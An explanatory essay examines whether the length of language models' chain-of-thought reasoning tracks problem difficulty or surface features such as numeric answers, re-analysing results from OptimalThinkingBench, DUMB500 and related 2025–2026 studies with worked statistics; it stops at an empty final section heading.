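# Does reasoning length in language models follow problem difficulty or surface features of the question?

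## Reasoning length, difficulty and surface features

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, this working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the complexity of the problem. Researchers disagree about how much its length depends on complexity. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that models write more on easy questions with a numeric answer than on other easy questions, and suggested heavy training on mathematics as the likely cause. A rival explanation is that questions with numeric answers need more computation, however easy they look to a person.

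### Thinking tokens

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Thinking tokens are the tokens in the chain of thought (OpenAI calls them reasoning tokens). Reasoning length is the number of thinking tokens a model generates for one question.

Researchers can see the whole output of most openly available models and measure reasoning length by counting the tokens between the markers that open and close the chain of thought, as Aggarwal and colleagues do. OpenAI hides the chain of thought but reports its length and offers a summary on request. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens.

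Counts of thinking tokens can mislead. Many models also have a non-thinking mode with no separate chain of thought, where the count is zero by definition even if the visible answer contains a page of working. Because working outside the thinking markers also helps a model reach a correct answer, Aggarwal and colleagues count the complete output for their hard problems. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so 500 tokens from one model are not quite the same amount of text as 500 from another. Programmers can often choose an effort setting, which ranges from "none" to "xhigh" in OpenAI's models and changes the length for every question. Comparisons between questions are therefore safest with one model at one setting.

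Longer reasoning costs more because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although the customer never sees them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed standard output at $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and $20 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At the Astra price, 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.5 cents and 20,000 cost $1. Longer reasoning also delays the final answer, because the model produces tokens one after another and the answer comes last. If the output reaches the programmer's limit, it may stop before any answer appears, and the customer still pays. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

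These costs explain the interest in overthinking, which here means using thinking tokens that do not improve the answer. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, use the word mainly for chains so long that the answers get worse. The wider sense is more useful here because a chain that leaves the answer unchanged still takes time and money.

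OpenAI's guide describes its models as "thinking harder" on complex tasks, but Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, object to the habit of treating a long chain as a sign of effort or of a hard question. They argue that developers reward a model only for its final answer, so there is little reason to expect the number of tokens before the answer to adapt to the problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) adds that a longer chain does not by itself show whether the model computed for more steps or went through a different kind of internal process.

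### Four measures of difficulty

Whether length follows difficulty depends on what one means by difficulty, and the literature uses at least four measures.

In human grading, a teacher or problem writer assigns each problem a difficulty level. MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, has five levels, and Aggarwal and colleagues take their easy mathematics questions from Levels 1 and 2. Human grades are easy to obtain and cover large collections. But graders judge what is hard for a student, and a problem may get a high grade because it needs one unusual idea, even if little working is needed after that.

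Human response time, the time people take to reach an answer, measures difficulty on a finer scale than five levels and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the question. However, it includes reading time, varies with the skill of the people sampled, and provides little information about questions that most of them cannot answer.

Difficulty can be measured by a model's error rate, which researchers estimate by sampling several answers and counting the wrong ones. To build their set of easy general questions, Aggarwal and colleagues had Llama-4-Maverick answer each candidate eight times and kept the question only if all eight answers matched the reference answer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) separates questions into those that are easy, those that are partially solvable and those that the model can hardly solve. Error rates depend on the model, so questions that are easy for Llama-4-Maverick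 may not be easy for a smaller model. A model can also answer wrongly because it lacks a fact, which longer reasoning will not supply.

*Required computation* is the number of steps a question needs, by a stated procedure or for a given model. Palod and colleagues count the operations that A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, carries out on each of their 30-by-30-cell mazes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) varies the size of puzzles, e.g. the number of disks or blocks. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Required computation is the most exact of the measures and the hardest to obtain, because most everyday questions have no agreed procedure. The model may also follow a different procedure from the one the researcher counted.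 Researchers can instead look for the shortest chain of reasoning with which a given model still answers correctly, but the result holds only for that model.

Two questions show how much these measures can differ: "How many time zones does Russia have?" (11) and "What is 4,738 times 6,294?" (29,820,972).

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is far harder than saying how many time zones Russia has, if difficulty is measured by required computation. The method taught at school takes sixteen single-digit products, plus carrying and adding four rows, whereas the time zones question takes one act of recall. Response time would probably give the same order, since the multiplication takes several minutes with pencil and paper and the recall takes a second or two for someone who knows the fact. Someone who doesn't know it won't work it out by thinking longer. Human grading could easily reverse the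 order, because long multiplication is primary-school work, while a quiz setter might well class the time zones question as hard because few people know the number. The model's error rate could go either way. One wrong digit makes the product wrong, but Russia has changed its number of time zones over the years, so a model's training text contains conflicting answers. Someone who says that a model "wrote too much for such an easy question" has therefore already chosen a measure of difficulty, often without stating it.

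### Surface features

A surface feature is a property of a question's wording, topic or format that can change while the required computation stays the same. Digits are one example, since "7 × 8" and "seven times eight" call for the same product. Equation notation is another, since "3x + 5 = 20" can be written as "tripling a number and adding five gives twenty." Subject vocabulary can also change, as when a subtraction is about the temperature of a bowl of soup instead of a reagent. A multiple-choice question can have twelve answer options instead of four, and if the added options are absurd, finding the right one is hardly more work.

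Aggarwal and colleagues name much the same cues: domain keywords, numerical tokens and option count. These surface features are not entirely separate from difficulty, since reading eight absurd options takes some computation, and so does turning a sentence into an equation. Answer format is another surface feature. Both questions in the pair above are numeric, meaning that the answer is a number, whether the model recalls it or calculates it, yet one needs a single step and the other needs dozens.

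### Post-training and verifiable rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. Hu and colleagues describe a two-step recipe for post-training that became dominant after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, which for reasoning models include written-out chains of thought. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

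In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's responses. For mathematics it compares the final answer with a key, and for code it runs a set of tests. As *DéjàQ* (2026) formulates it, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. Qualities such as helpfulness are hard to score this way, so developers use a second model trained on human preferences or labels, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Programs can check answers most reliably in mathematics and code, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this kind of training often concentrates on them.

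That formula has no term for length, although developers can add one. Palod and colleagues therefore object to reading length as effort, but their objection goes a little too far. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward, including those in the chain of thought. If long chains end in correct answers more often than short ones on some type of question, training can make long chains more likely on that type, even without a reward for length. Fine-tuning affects length more directly, because the model learns to copy the example chains, including their length.

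### Three hypotheses

According to the *computation hypothesis*, reasoning length follows the amount of computation a question requires. If this is right, rewording a question without changing the steps should not change the length of the chain, and adding steps should lengthen it even when the question looks the same. The time-zone question should get a short chain and the multiplication a long one. Easy numeric questions may still get longer chains than other easy questions, but only to the extent that they need more steps. The number of steps can also differ between models. A model that has firmly memorized the number 11 needs only one step, while one that has not may have to list the zones and count them.

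According to the *surface hypothesis*, reasoning length follows surface features of the question, regardless of how much work the problem requires. Rewriting a question with digits or technical terms should then lengthen the reasoning chain, and two questions that look alike should get chains of similar length even if one needs many more steps. The hypothesis doesn't explain why length is sensitive to surface features, so any feature might lengthen or shorten the chain.

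According to the *learned-cue hypothesis*, reasoning length follows surface features because, in training, those features predicted how much computation a question required. In a collection of mathematics problems, digits and equations usually indicate that a calculation is needed. A model that responded to them with a long chain would have been right most of the time in training, but would go wrong on a question such as the one about Russia, where "how many" introduces a fact. This hypothesis is more specific than the surface hypothesis because it predicts that only features that accompanied long calculations in training should lengthen the chain. A model trained on a different mixture, such as one with thousands of numeric trivia questions that reward a quick answer, should respond less to those features.

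| Hypothesis | New wording, same computation | Same look, more computation | Training in which the feature no longer signals computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Length stays the same | Length grows | Length still follows computation |
| Surface | Length changes | Length stays the same | No definite prediction |
| Learned cue | Length changes if the feature signalled computation in training | Length stays the same | The feature loses its effect |

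A model's reasoning length could depend partly on the number of steps a problem needs, as the computation hypothesis holds, and partly on how the question looks, as the learned-cue hypothesis holds. In that case, the useful result is the size of each influence. Mathematics problems don't separate the two hypotheses well because problems with more notation also tend to need more steps, so both predict longer chains for harder problems.

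### Across questions and within one question

The simplest evidence is a correlation between difficulty and reasoning length across, say, several hundred questions. Such a correlation is hard to interpret because questions differ in many ways at once. Suppose half the questions are about historical figures and the other half are multiplications. The multiplications need more steps, contain more digits and come from a different subject, so if their reasoning is longer, any of these three differences could be responsible. A statistical adjustment for required computation would help, but this is rarely measured for general questions.

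A comparison within one question avoids this problem because whatever stays the same about the question cannot explain differences between responses. Such comparisons take two forms, which test different things. In one, the researcher samples many responses to exactly the same question and compares the long ones with the short ones. *To Think or Not to Think* measures each response's length as its distance, in standard deviations, from the average length of the correct responses to that question. A 900-token chain then counts as long if the correct responses average 300 tokens and short if they average 3,000. This method can show whether longer responses tend to have better answers, but not why the average is 300 or 3,000, because the computation the question requires and its surface features stay the same.

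In the other form, the researcher writes two versions of a question that differ in one surface feature but have the same answer and steps. A consistent difference in reasoning length between the versions is evidence against the computation hypothesis in its pure form. Keeping the steps the same is difficult, because rewriting an equation as a word problem, for example, adds the step of setting up the equation. The researcher has to show that such additions are too small to explain the difference in length.

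## Easy questions compared by subject and answer type

The claim that easy numeric questions get longer chains is based on a comparison across questions, so it has the weaknesses of that method. Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University built OptimalThinkingBench mainly to penalise models that write too much on easy questions or too little on hard ones, rather than to explain reasoning length. They then broke down the results on the easy questions by subject and answer type. The reliability of this breakdown depends on how they made the questions.

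### The questions and the filter

The easy half of the benchmark consists of 1,327 general questions and 133 mathematics problems. For the general questions, Aggarwal and colleagues took a list of 72 domains, from law and musicology to mining engineering, from an existing collection of graduate-level questions. They had Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with no thinking mode, write up to five questions per domain for each of four answer types: a number, a choice from a list, a word or short phrase, and a longer free answer. The questions were meant to need no more than 10 or 20 tokens of thinking, and could ask for a fact, a very basic inference or very basic mathematics. Numeric questions also needed a single answer that would not change from year to year, which ruled out questions such as how many people worldwide have diabetes.

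Every subject includes questions of every answer type, with about 330 questions per type across all subjects. A difference between answer types therefore can't be explained by subject alone.

The eight-out-of-eight filter is less strict than it sounds, because Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions and reference answers and also judged whether its own eight answers matched. An error it makes every time would get through. There were at most 1,440 candidates (five questions for each of four types in 72 domains), and the filter removed no more than 8% of them. It ensures a very low error rate for one model but does not equalise the number of steps the questions require. Llama-4-Maverick can presumably convert one metre to centimetres as reliably as it can name a capital city, but only the conversion involves a calculation.

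The 133 mathematics problems did not go through the filter, so the evidence that they are easy is their low grade in MATH.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran 33 models, counting a model twice if it has both a thinking and a non-thinking mode. Sixteen wrote a chain of thought. A correct answer scores 1 − T/1,000, where T is the number of thinking tokens, so a correct answer after 250 thinking tokens scores 0.75. Wrong answers and those that use 1,000 or more thinking tokens score 0. For a single response, this is equivalent to their measure, the area under a curve of accuracy against token budget. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gets 98.1% of the easy questions right with thinking switched on but scores only 16.3 out of 100.

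For the hard half of the benchmark, they looked for tasks on which a small thinking model beats a much larger non-thinking one. They chose 550 puzzles and calculations of 11 kinds, plus 60 competition mathematics problems. The table gives their results for seven of the thinking models.

| Model | Accuracy, easy questions | Thinking tokens per easy question | Output tokens per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
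| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 154 | 4,968 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 235 | 6,273 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 467 | 8,937 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 706 | 14,035 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek) | 91.5% | 1,172 | 11,763 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 98.1% | 1,588 | 13,858 |
| Magistral-Small (Mistral) | 95.7% | 3,303 | 16,788 |

Magistral-Small generates 21 times as many thinking tokens as GPT-OSS-120B on the same easy questions and is slightly less accurate. The questions are identical, so the gap must come from the models. Within each model, length roughly follows difficulty, since all seven generate at least five times as many tokens on the hard questions as on the easy ones. The count for hard questions includes the visible answer, but this matters little if those answers are typically only a few tokens long, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. A more serious problem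 is that mazes and Go puzzles look nothing like quiz questions, so a model that responded only to appearance could show the same gap between hard and easy questions.

### Mathematics against general questions

Aggarwal and colleagues contradict themselves on whether mathematics or general questions cause more overthinking. In the body of the paper, they write that models are more accurate on the mathematics problems than on the general questions, and that "the latter also results in much higher overthinking," where "the latter" can only mean the general questions. But in the next sentence they report that GPT-OSS-20B thinks ten times more on mathematics, and in the chart's caption they write that mathematics questions invoke greater overthinking than general ones. All three statements appear in the version dated 7 October 2025. They most likely wrote "latter" when they meant "former".

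The paper's tables support the caption, but showing this takes some arithmetic. Qwen3-8B averages 1,588 thinking tokens on the easy half as a whole and 854 on its general questions. If the overall figure is a plain average of the general and mathematics figures, the mathematics figure is 2 × 1,588 − 854, or about 2,300. This number is inferred and does not appear in the paper, but only a plain average fits the accuracy figures. Qwen3-8B got 98.1% right overall and 96.3% on the general questions, so a plain average implies 99.9% on mathematics. Counting every question equally would imply 116%, which is impossible.

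By the same calculation, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averages 562 tokens on general questions and about 1,780 on mathematics, so both models write roughly three times as much on the mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B averages 467 tokens overall, with a tenfold gap between the two subjects, which implies about 85 tokens on a general question and 850 on a mathematics problem.

The thinking-token counts in the table above also give 133 mathematics problems the same weight as 1,327 general questions, so they overstate what a model writes on an ordinary easy question. For Qwen3-8B the better figure is 854 tokens, which is still a lot for a fact the model could state in one line. In an appendix on model size, Aggarwal and colleagues report similar figures for general questions, from 750 tokens for the smallest Qwen3 model to 950 for the largest. But the accuracies in that appendix are about ten points lower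 than in their other tables, so its results may come from a different run.

The gap in reasoning length between mathematics and general knowledge questions does little to show whether length follows difficulty or surface features, because even an easy competition problem usually takes more steps than recalling a capital city. One could even call GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour sensible, since it writes almost nothing when recall is enough and several hundred tokens when the answer has to be worked out.

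### Engineering against history

Within the general questions, models wrote longer reasoning chains for science, engineering and economics than for history. Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the subjects with longer chains were also harder, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of items on two scales and runs from −1 to 1. A subject's average thinking length had a correlation of −0.46 with accuracy (p = 0.1) and 0.29 with the improvement over the non-thinking versions of the models (p = 0.33). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that models cannot adjust their thinking to the complexity of a domain.

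That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. A correlation of −0.46 across all 72 domains would have had a p value far below 0.001. The reported p values fit a sample of about 13, so the researchers seem to have compared broad subject groups instead, though this too is an inference. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a fairly strong relationship could easily miss it.

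The correlation with accuracy is negative and the correlation with improvement is positive, so subjects with longer chains tended to have more errors and to benefit more from thinking. We would expect both patterns if models wrote more on harder subjects, but with 13 data points they could easily be due to chance, so they don't support the computation hypothesis either.

The filter weakens the test further because it kept only questions that one model always answers as expected. Accuracy is therefore close to its ceiling in every subject, with very little variation that length could track. Questions answered with equal accuracy can also require different amounts of work. For example, an easy engineering question may require a simple formula, while an easy history question requires only a name.

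### Numeric answers and digits in the question

The comparison by answer type is more informative because it draws on the same 72 domains for each type. Aggarwal and colleagues report that, in all the models they analysed, reasoning chains were of similar length for multiple-choice and open-ended questions and substantially longer for numeric ones. They don't quantify the difference in the text, so it is hard to compare with the threefold gap for mathematics.

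They add that these numeric questions, unlike the MATH problems, are mostly factual. They suggest that post-training emphasises mathematical tasks, which "causes models to conflate numerical tokens with computational complexity," though they qualify this with "likely" in the body of the paper and "possibly" in the appendix. They reject the rival explanation, that numeric questions need more computation, because thinking did not significantly raise accuracy on those questions in four of the five models they tested.

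The explanation refers to numbers in the prompt, and the appendix states that mathematical tokens in prompts trigger longer thinking. But the researchers sorted the questions by type of answer and never varied the digits in the question. Digits in the question and a numeric answer don't always occur together. "How many time zones does Russia have?" has a numeric answer but contains no digits, while "Which treaty ended the War of 1812?" contains four digits but has a name for an answer. Longer chains on numeric questions could come from digits, the phrase "how many", the expectation of a numeric answer, or actual calculation. Telling these apart would require comparing questions with and without digits, separately for numeric and other answers.

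The study also was not designed to compare models that differ only in the amount of mathematics in their post-training, but one pair among its 33 models comes close. DeepScaleR-1.5B is DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B with further reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. On the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench, it averaged 1,022 thinking tokens, against 1,466 for the original, so in this case more mathematics training went with shorter reasoning chains.

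*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for secondary-school students. The further training raised the average length from 590 to 1,358 tokens on the school problems but lowered it from 14,195 to 8,473 on the competition problems. More mathematics in training therefore does not always mean longer chains, at least for this pair. The pair is also an imperfect test of the effect of more mathematics, because the training method changed too. DeepSeek made the original by fine-tuning on example chains, and the later version added reinforcement learning.

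Aggarwal and colleagues also print three chains in which a model reached the right answer early and then abandoned it. To make sure these were not accidents, they generated 128 responses per model and chose questions on which the difference in performance was statistically significant. Only the question about Russia's time zones is numeric. The model recalls 11, lists the zones it can remember, subtracts UTC+3 from UTC+12, considers a 2014 reform and finally answers 9. In the other two chains, one model switches between the ozone layer and the stratosphere, and another between Ariana Grande and Lady Gaga as the singer of "Thank U, Next". Questions without numbers can therefore also produce long, useless chains. The numeric example differs in that the model could check its memory by counting and subtracting, which it could not do with a singer's name.

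### DUMB500

Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, wrote 500 easy questions by hand. Their collection, DUMB500, has four parts: mathematics (sums, comparisons, unit conversions), casual chat and common sense ("Is water wet?"), basic programming, and small writing tasks such as translating a sentence. They count a question as easy if a person can answer it without effort.

They give detailed figures for one small model, DeepSeek's R1-1.5B, on DUMB500 and three harder collections: MATH500 (problems from MATH), GPQA (expert-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The counts cover the whole output, including the visible answer.

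| Collection | Correct responses | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DUMB500 | 58% | 3,570 |
| MATH500 | 47% | 3,015 |
| GPQA | 15% | 2,815 |
| ZebraLogic | 3% | 3,861 |

R1-1.5B wrote more on questions that people find trivial than on competition mathematics (MATH500) or expert science (GPQA), so its reasoning length did not follow difficulty as people judge it. The model failed on 42% of its attempts at the easy questions, so they were not trivial for it. But its error rate does not explain the lengths either, because GPQA is much harder for the model than MATH500, yet its reasoning on GPQA was slightly shorter.

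Within each of three collections, MATH500, GPQA and ZebraLogic, Pu and colleagues found that harder questions clearly got longer responses. They measured the difficulty of each question by its error rate, averaged over several models. Length also varied considerably between attempts at the same question. It seems that length can follow difficulty among questions of one kind without following it across kinds. A learned cue could produce this pattern by setting a typical length for each kind of question, which then varies with the work each question takes. Differences in what the collections require could also produce it, since a model that doesn't know a chemistry fact may give up early, while a model working on a logic puzzle can always try another case.

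Pu and colleagues could also have used DUMB500 to compare easy mathematics with easy chat. They plot token counts for each of its four parts, but use them to compare models. Models that wrote more were no more accurate on the mathematics questions and tended to score worse on the other three parts. The marking may partly explain the lower scores, since the criteria for chat and writing tasks reward concise responses. It is also unclear whether the main figures cover all of DUMB500 or only its mathematics part, because the table and the discussion describe them differently.

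### Knowledge, mathematics and logic

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, an August 2025 report by Nous Research, a developer of open models, covers many models but only 19 questions. These were 5 knowledge questions, 6 mathematics problems (four from the AIME and two altered copies) and 8 logic puzzles, and each model answered each question five times. On average, models used hundreds of tokens on knowledge questions such as the capital of Australia or the number of days in February in a leap year. They used up to several thousand on the mathematics problems.

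Subject and difficulty change together here, so either could explain the difference between knowledge and mathematics questions. Some closer comparisons are more useful. Nous Research changed the expression n² + 9 to n² + 7 in one AIME problem. Models had probably not seen the altered version, but response length hardly changed. If they had been reciting the original solution from memory, the altered problem should have required a longer response.

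Logic puzzles gave the opposite result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal that there is no car behind it, and the contestant has to decide whether to switch, which is the better choice. Nous Research also used an inverted version with two cars and one donkey, in which the host reveals a car and the contestant should stay. The famous version got a short chain and the inverted one a much longer chain, even though the two look very similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recalled the answer to the famous version and calculated probabilities for the other. The same happened with a puzzle about four people crossing a bridge at night, where the version with no solution got the longest chains of all.

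This is a case of "same look, more computation", at least if computation means the steps a given model still needs after using what it remembers. The reasoning got longer, which only the computation hypothesis predicts. However, there are only eight puzzles, some of the altered versions are ambiguous, and many models got them wrong, so some of the extra length may be confusion rather than useful work. Still, the result is hard to explain by vocabulary or format alone.

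Nous Research found that open models used about three times as many tokens as closed ones on the knowledge questions, and Magistral used up to ten times as many as the most efficient closed models. On mathematics and logic, open models used less than twice as many. Developers' choices seem to affect length most when a question needs no reasoning. When DeepSeek's R1-0528 is asked which continent Brazil is on, its chain of thought reaches South America almost at once, then goes on to whether the user has a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. The chain from gpt-oss-120b repeats the question and gives the answer.

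Even in mathematics, a long chain of reasoning does not necessarily mean that a problem requires much computation. On an AIME problem about apples on six trees, R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b only 268. Both arrived at 220, so 268 tokens were enough to solve the problem. The difference is partly stylistic, because gpt-oss-120b writes in clipped phrases and leaves out most formatting. It is also partly because R1-0528 repeatedly checks its answer after finding it.

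### Measurements from 2026

All the benchmark comparisons above use models from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 include newer models but measure somewhat different things.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, collected results for 27 model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on seven mostly hard benchmarks. Their score divides the gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points, by the factor by which reasoning multiplies the number of tokens:

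score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

Wani and colleagues score the return on reasoning so that a gain of five points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1. AIME 2025 had the highest average score, and programming problems and complex instruction following also scored above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which they class as knowledge recall, scored low. GPT-5.2's scores at medium effort were 8.0 on AIME 2025 and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, and at its highest setting they fell to 3.8 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that a task's structure predicts the return on reasoning better than its difficulty does.

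The score does not show which subjects get the longest chains, since a low value may reflect a small gain in accuracy or a large increase in tokens. The comparison also includes no easy questions, and "recall" is a loose description of MMLU-Pro, which includes mathematics and physics. The results do show that long chains are useful on hard mathematics and much less useful on questions that mainly test knowledge. Under the learned-cue hypothesis, a model would waste tokens by carrying long chains over from mathematics to recall questions, but the score does not show whether this happens.

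A better design would sort questions by both subject and difficulty. Shim and colleagues do this for MMLU-Pro, grading the questions within each discipline by the average accuracy of ten strong models. Average length rose from 1,721 tokens on easy questions to 3,602 on medium ones. This agrees with the results within individual collections in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* and extends them beyond mathematics and science. However, the models Shim and colleagues tested have only 1.5 billion parameters and are a poor guide to the leading systems of 2026.

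*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied what models write when thinking is off, has the closest thing to a new test by subject. It used MMLU, an older set of four-option multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026, gave only the answer least often on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (between 0.3% and 36.4% of replies), and they were most accurate on those questions. Since every question has the same format, the type of answer cannot explain why these subjects get more visible working. As with engineering and history, the low error rate could mean that the working is unnecessary or that it is the reason for the high accuracy.

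Lei and colleagues also compared answer types, with different results from OptimalThinkingBench. Visible reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed it in 99.9% of responses even with thinking off. When they rewrote the same questions in several formats, models more readily replied with only the answer if the question included the candidate answers. Aggarwal and colleagues had found chains of similar length for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Both results can be right, because Lei and colleagues measured whether a reply shows any reasoning, while Aggarwal and colleagues measured the length of a separate chain of thought. Neither the categories in *Thinking Inertia* nor the benchmarks in *The Reasoning Tax* separate easy numeric questions from other easy questions, so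 the finding about numeric answers still rests on models from 2025 and earlier.

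## Whether numeric questions need more computation

If numeric questions took more work, we would expect longer chains on them. Aggarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because of their accuracy results, but those results are weaker evidence against it than the researchers suggest, and in one respect they support it.

### The case for more computation

Some of the easy questions involve a calculation, such as converting the length of a one-metre steel rod to centimetres. Asking for numeric answers in surveying or mechanics is likely to produce such questions, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't say how many of theirs involve a conversion, a sum or a count.

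A numeric answer also has to be exactly right, so a model that answers 9 time zones instead of 11 gets no credit. On a multiple-choice question, a rough estimate may be enough to rule out three of the four options. For a free-answer question about the causes of a war, the judging model accepts any answer that matches the reference in substance.

Finally, a model can check a number by redoing the sum or counting again. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The whole calculation is then right about 90% of the time, and a check that catches and corrects half of the errors raises this to 95%. If training rewards correct answers and does not penalize length, the added accuracy justifies the extra tokens. On this view, longer chains on numeric questions are a reasonable response to questions that have more steps and less tolerance for error.

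### Accuracy gains by answer type

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the thinking and non-thinking modes of five Qwen3 models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when thinking is on. The averages in the last row are not in the paper.

| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
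| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Only one of the numeric gains is statistically significant, presumably the smallest model's 4.5 points.

But numeric questions are the only answer type on which all five models improve with thinking. The numeric gain is the largest of the four answer types for three models, ties for largest for Qwen3-14B, and is 0.2 points behind the gain on short answers for Qwen3-1.7B. If the models got about 95% of the numeric questions right without thinking, an average gain of 2.1 points would remove about two fifths of their errors. This is what one would expect if numeric questions did need somewhat more computation.

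Aggarwal and colleagues also conflate the claim that a question takes more steps with the claim that thinking improves accuracy on it. A question can take more steps than another and still show no gain from thinking, because the model can carry out a few easy steps without writing them down. Accuracy gains therefore indicate whether a particular model needs a long chain, not how many steps the question takes.

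The same table may not support Aggarwal and colleagues' claim that Qwen3's non-thinking modes are clearly less accurate on numeric questions than the older Qwen2.5 models. The entries for numeric questions are 0.0, 2.8 and 2.1, and if they follow the same sign convention as the rest of the table, two of them are improvements. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that adding a thinking mode may have weakened the non-thinking one. If so, part of the gain from thinking on numeric questions would only make up for that loss.

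### What 330 questions can detect

The benchmark has about 330 numeric questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for judging differences on a test of this kind. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 330, the standard error of an accuracy is 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between two such accuracies, treated as separate samples, it is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.3 points. This threshold drops to about 2.8 points if thinking raises accuracy towards 98%, because scores vary less near 100%. Only the gain of 4.5 points exceeds the threshold.

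A real gain can also miss the threshold by chance. If accuracy starts at 95%, the true gain must be about 3.8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which means thinking would have to remove about three quarters of all errors. A true gain of 2 points would reach significance only about one time in four. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that many standard language test sets are too small for the effects that researchers claim to find with them.

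The nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that thinking has no effect. For Qwen3-235B, the gain from thinking was 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 4.7. The data are compatible with thinking doing slight harm or correcting nearly every mistake the model makes.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. Both modes answer the same questions, so one can compare them question by question, and the standard error of the difference becomes

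SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two modes' scores. If r is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.3 to 2.35 points, and Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.3 lands just below it. If r is 0.8, the threshold is 1.5 and the gains of both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B pass. Aggarwal and colleagues don't name their test or report the correlation.

Pairing matters because the same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. A gain of 2.3 points on 330 questions is a net gain of about eight questions. If thinking corrected eight answers and spoiled none, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance would be 0.008, which is strong evidence of a benefit. If it corrected twelve and spoiled four, the probability would be 0.08, which is too high to pass the significance test.

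Aggarwal and colleagues ran each model eight times, which helps a little. Miller shows that repeated answers reduce the noise within each question, but only more questions can reduce the variation between questions. He also warns against treating repeated answers as if each came from a new question. Pooling all 2,640 answers that way would have lowered the threshold to about 1.2 points, and three of the five numeric gains would have passed. Aggarwal and colleagues report only one, so they presumably avoided this mistake.

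The five models' results can't be combined as if they were independent, because the models come from the same developer and family and answered the same questions for the same judge. If the results were independent and thinking had no effect, the chance of five positive gains would be about 3%, but one faulty reference answer could affect all five. Miller describes a similar case in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 translations as separate questions makes the standard error almost half of what it should be.

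The average numeric gain of 2.1 points would be 2.7 standard errors from zero if the five models' results were independent, but only 1.2 if they always moved together. The actual figure is between the two. Because the models' results are partly correlated, four non-significant results from this family are not four independent failures to find an effect.

The computation hypothesis also predicts that thinking helps more on numeric questions than on the others, which the significance marks do not test. The average benefit of thinking is 1.4 points larger on numeric questions than on the other three types, but there are too few questions to establish a difference that small. The table weakly supports the computation hypothesis but does not confirm it.

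### Near-perfect scores and visible working

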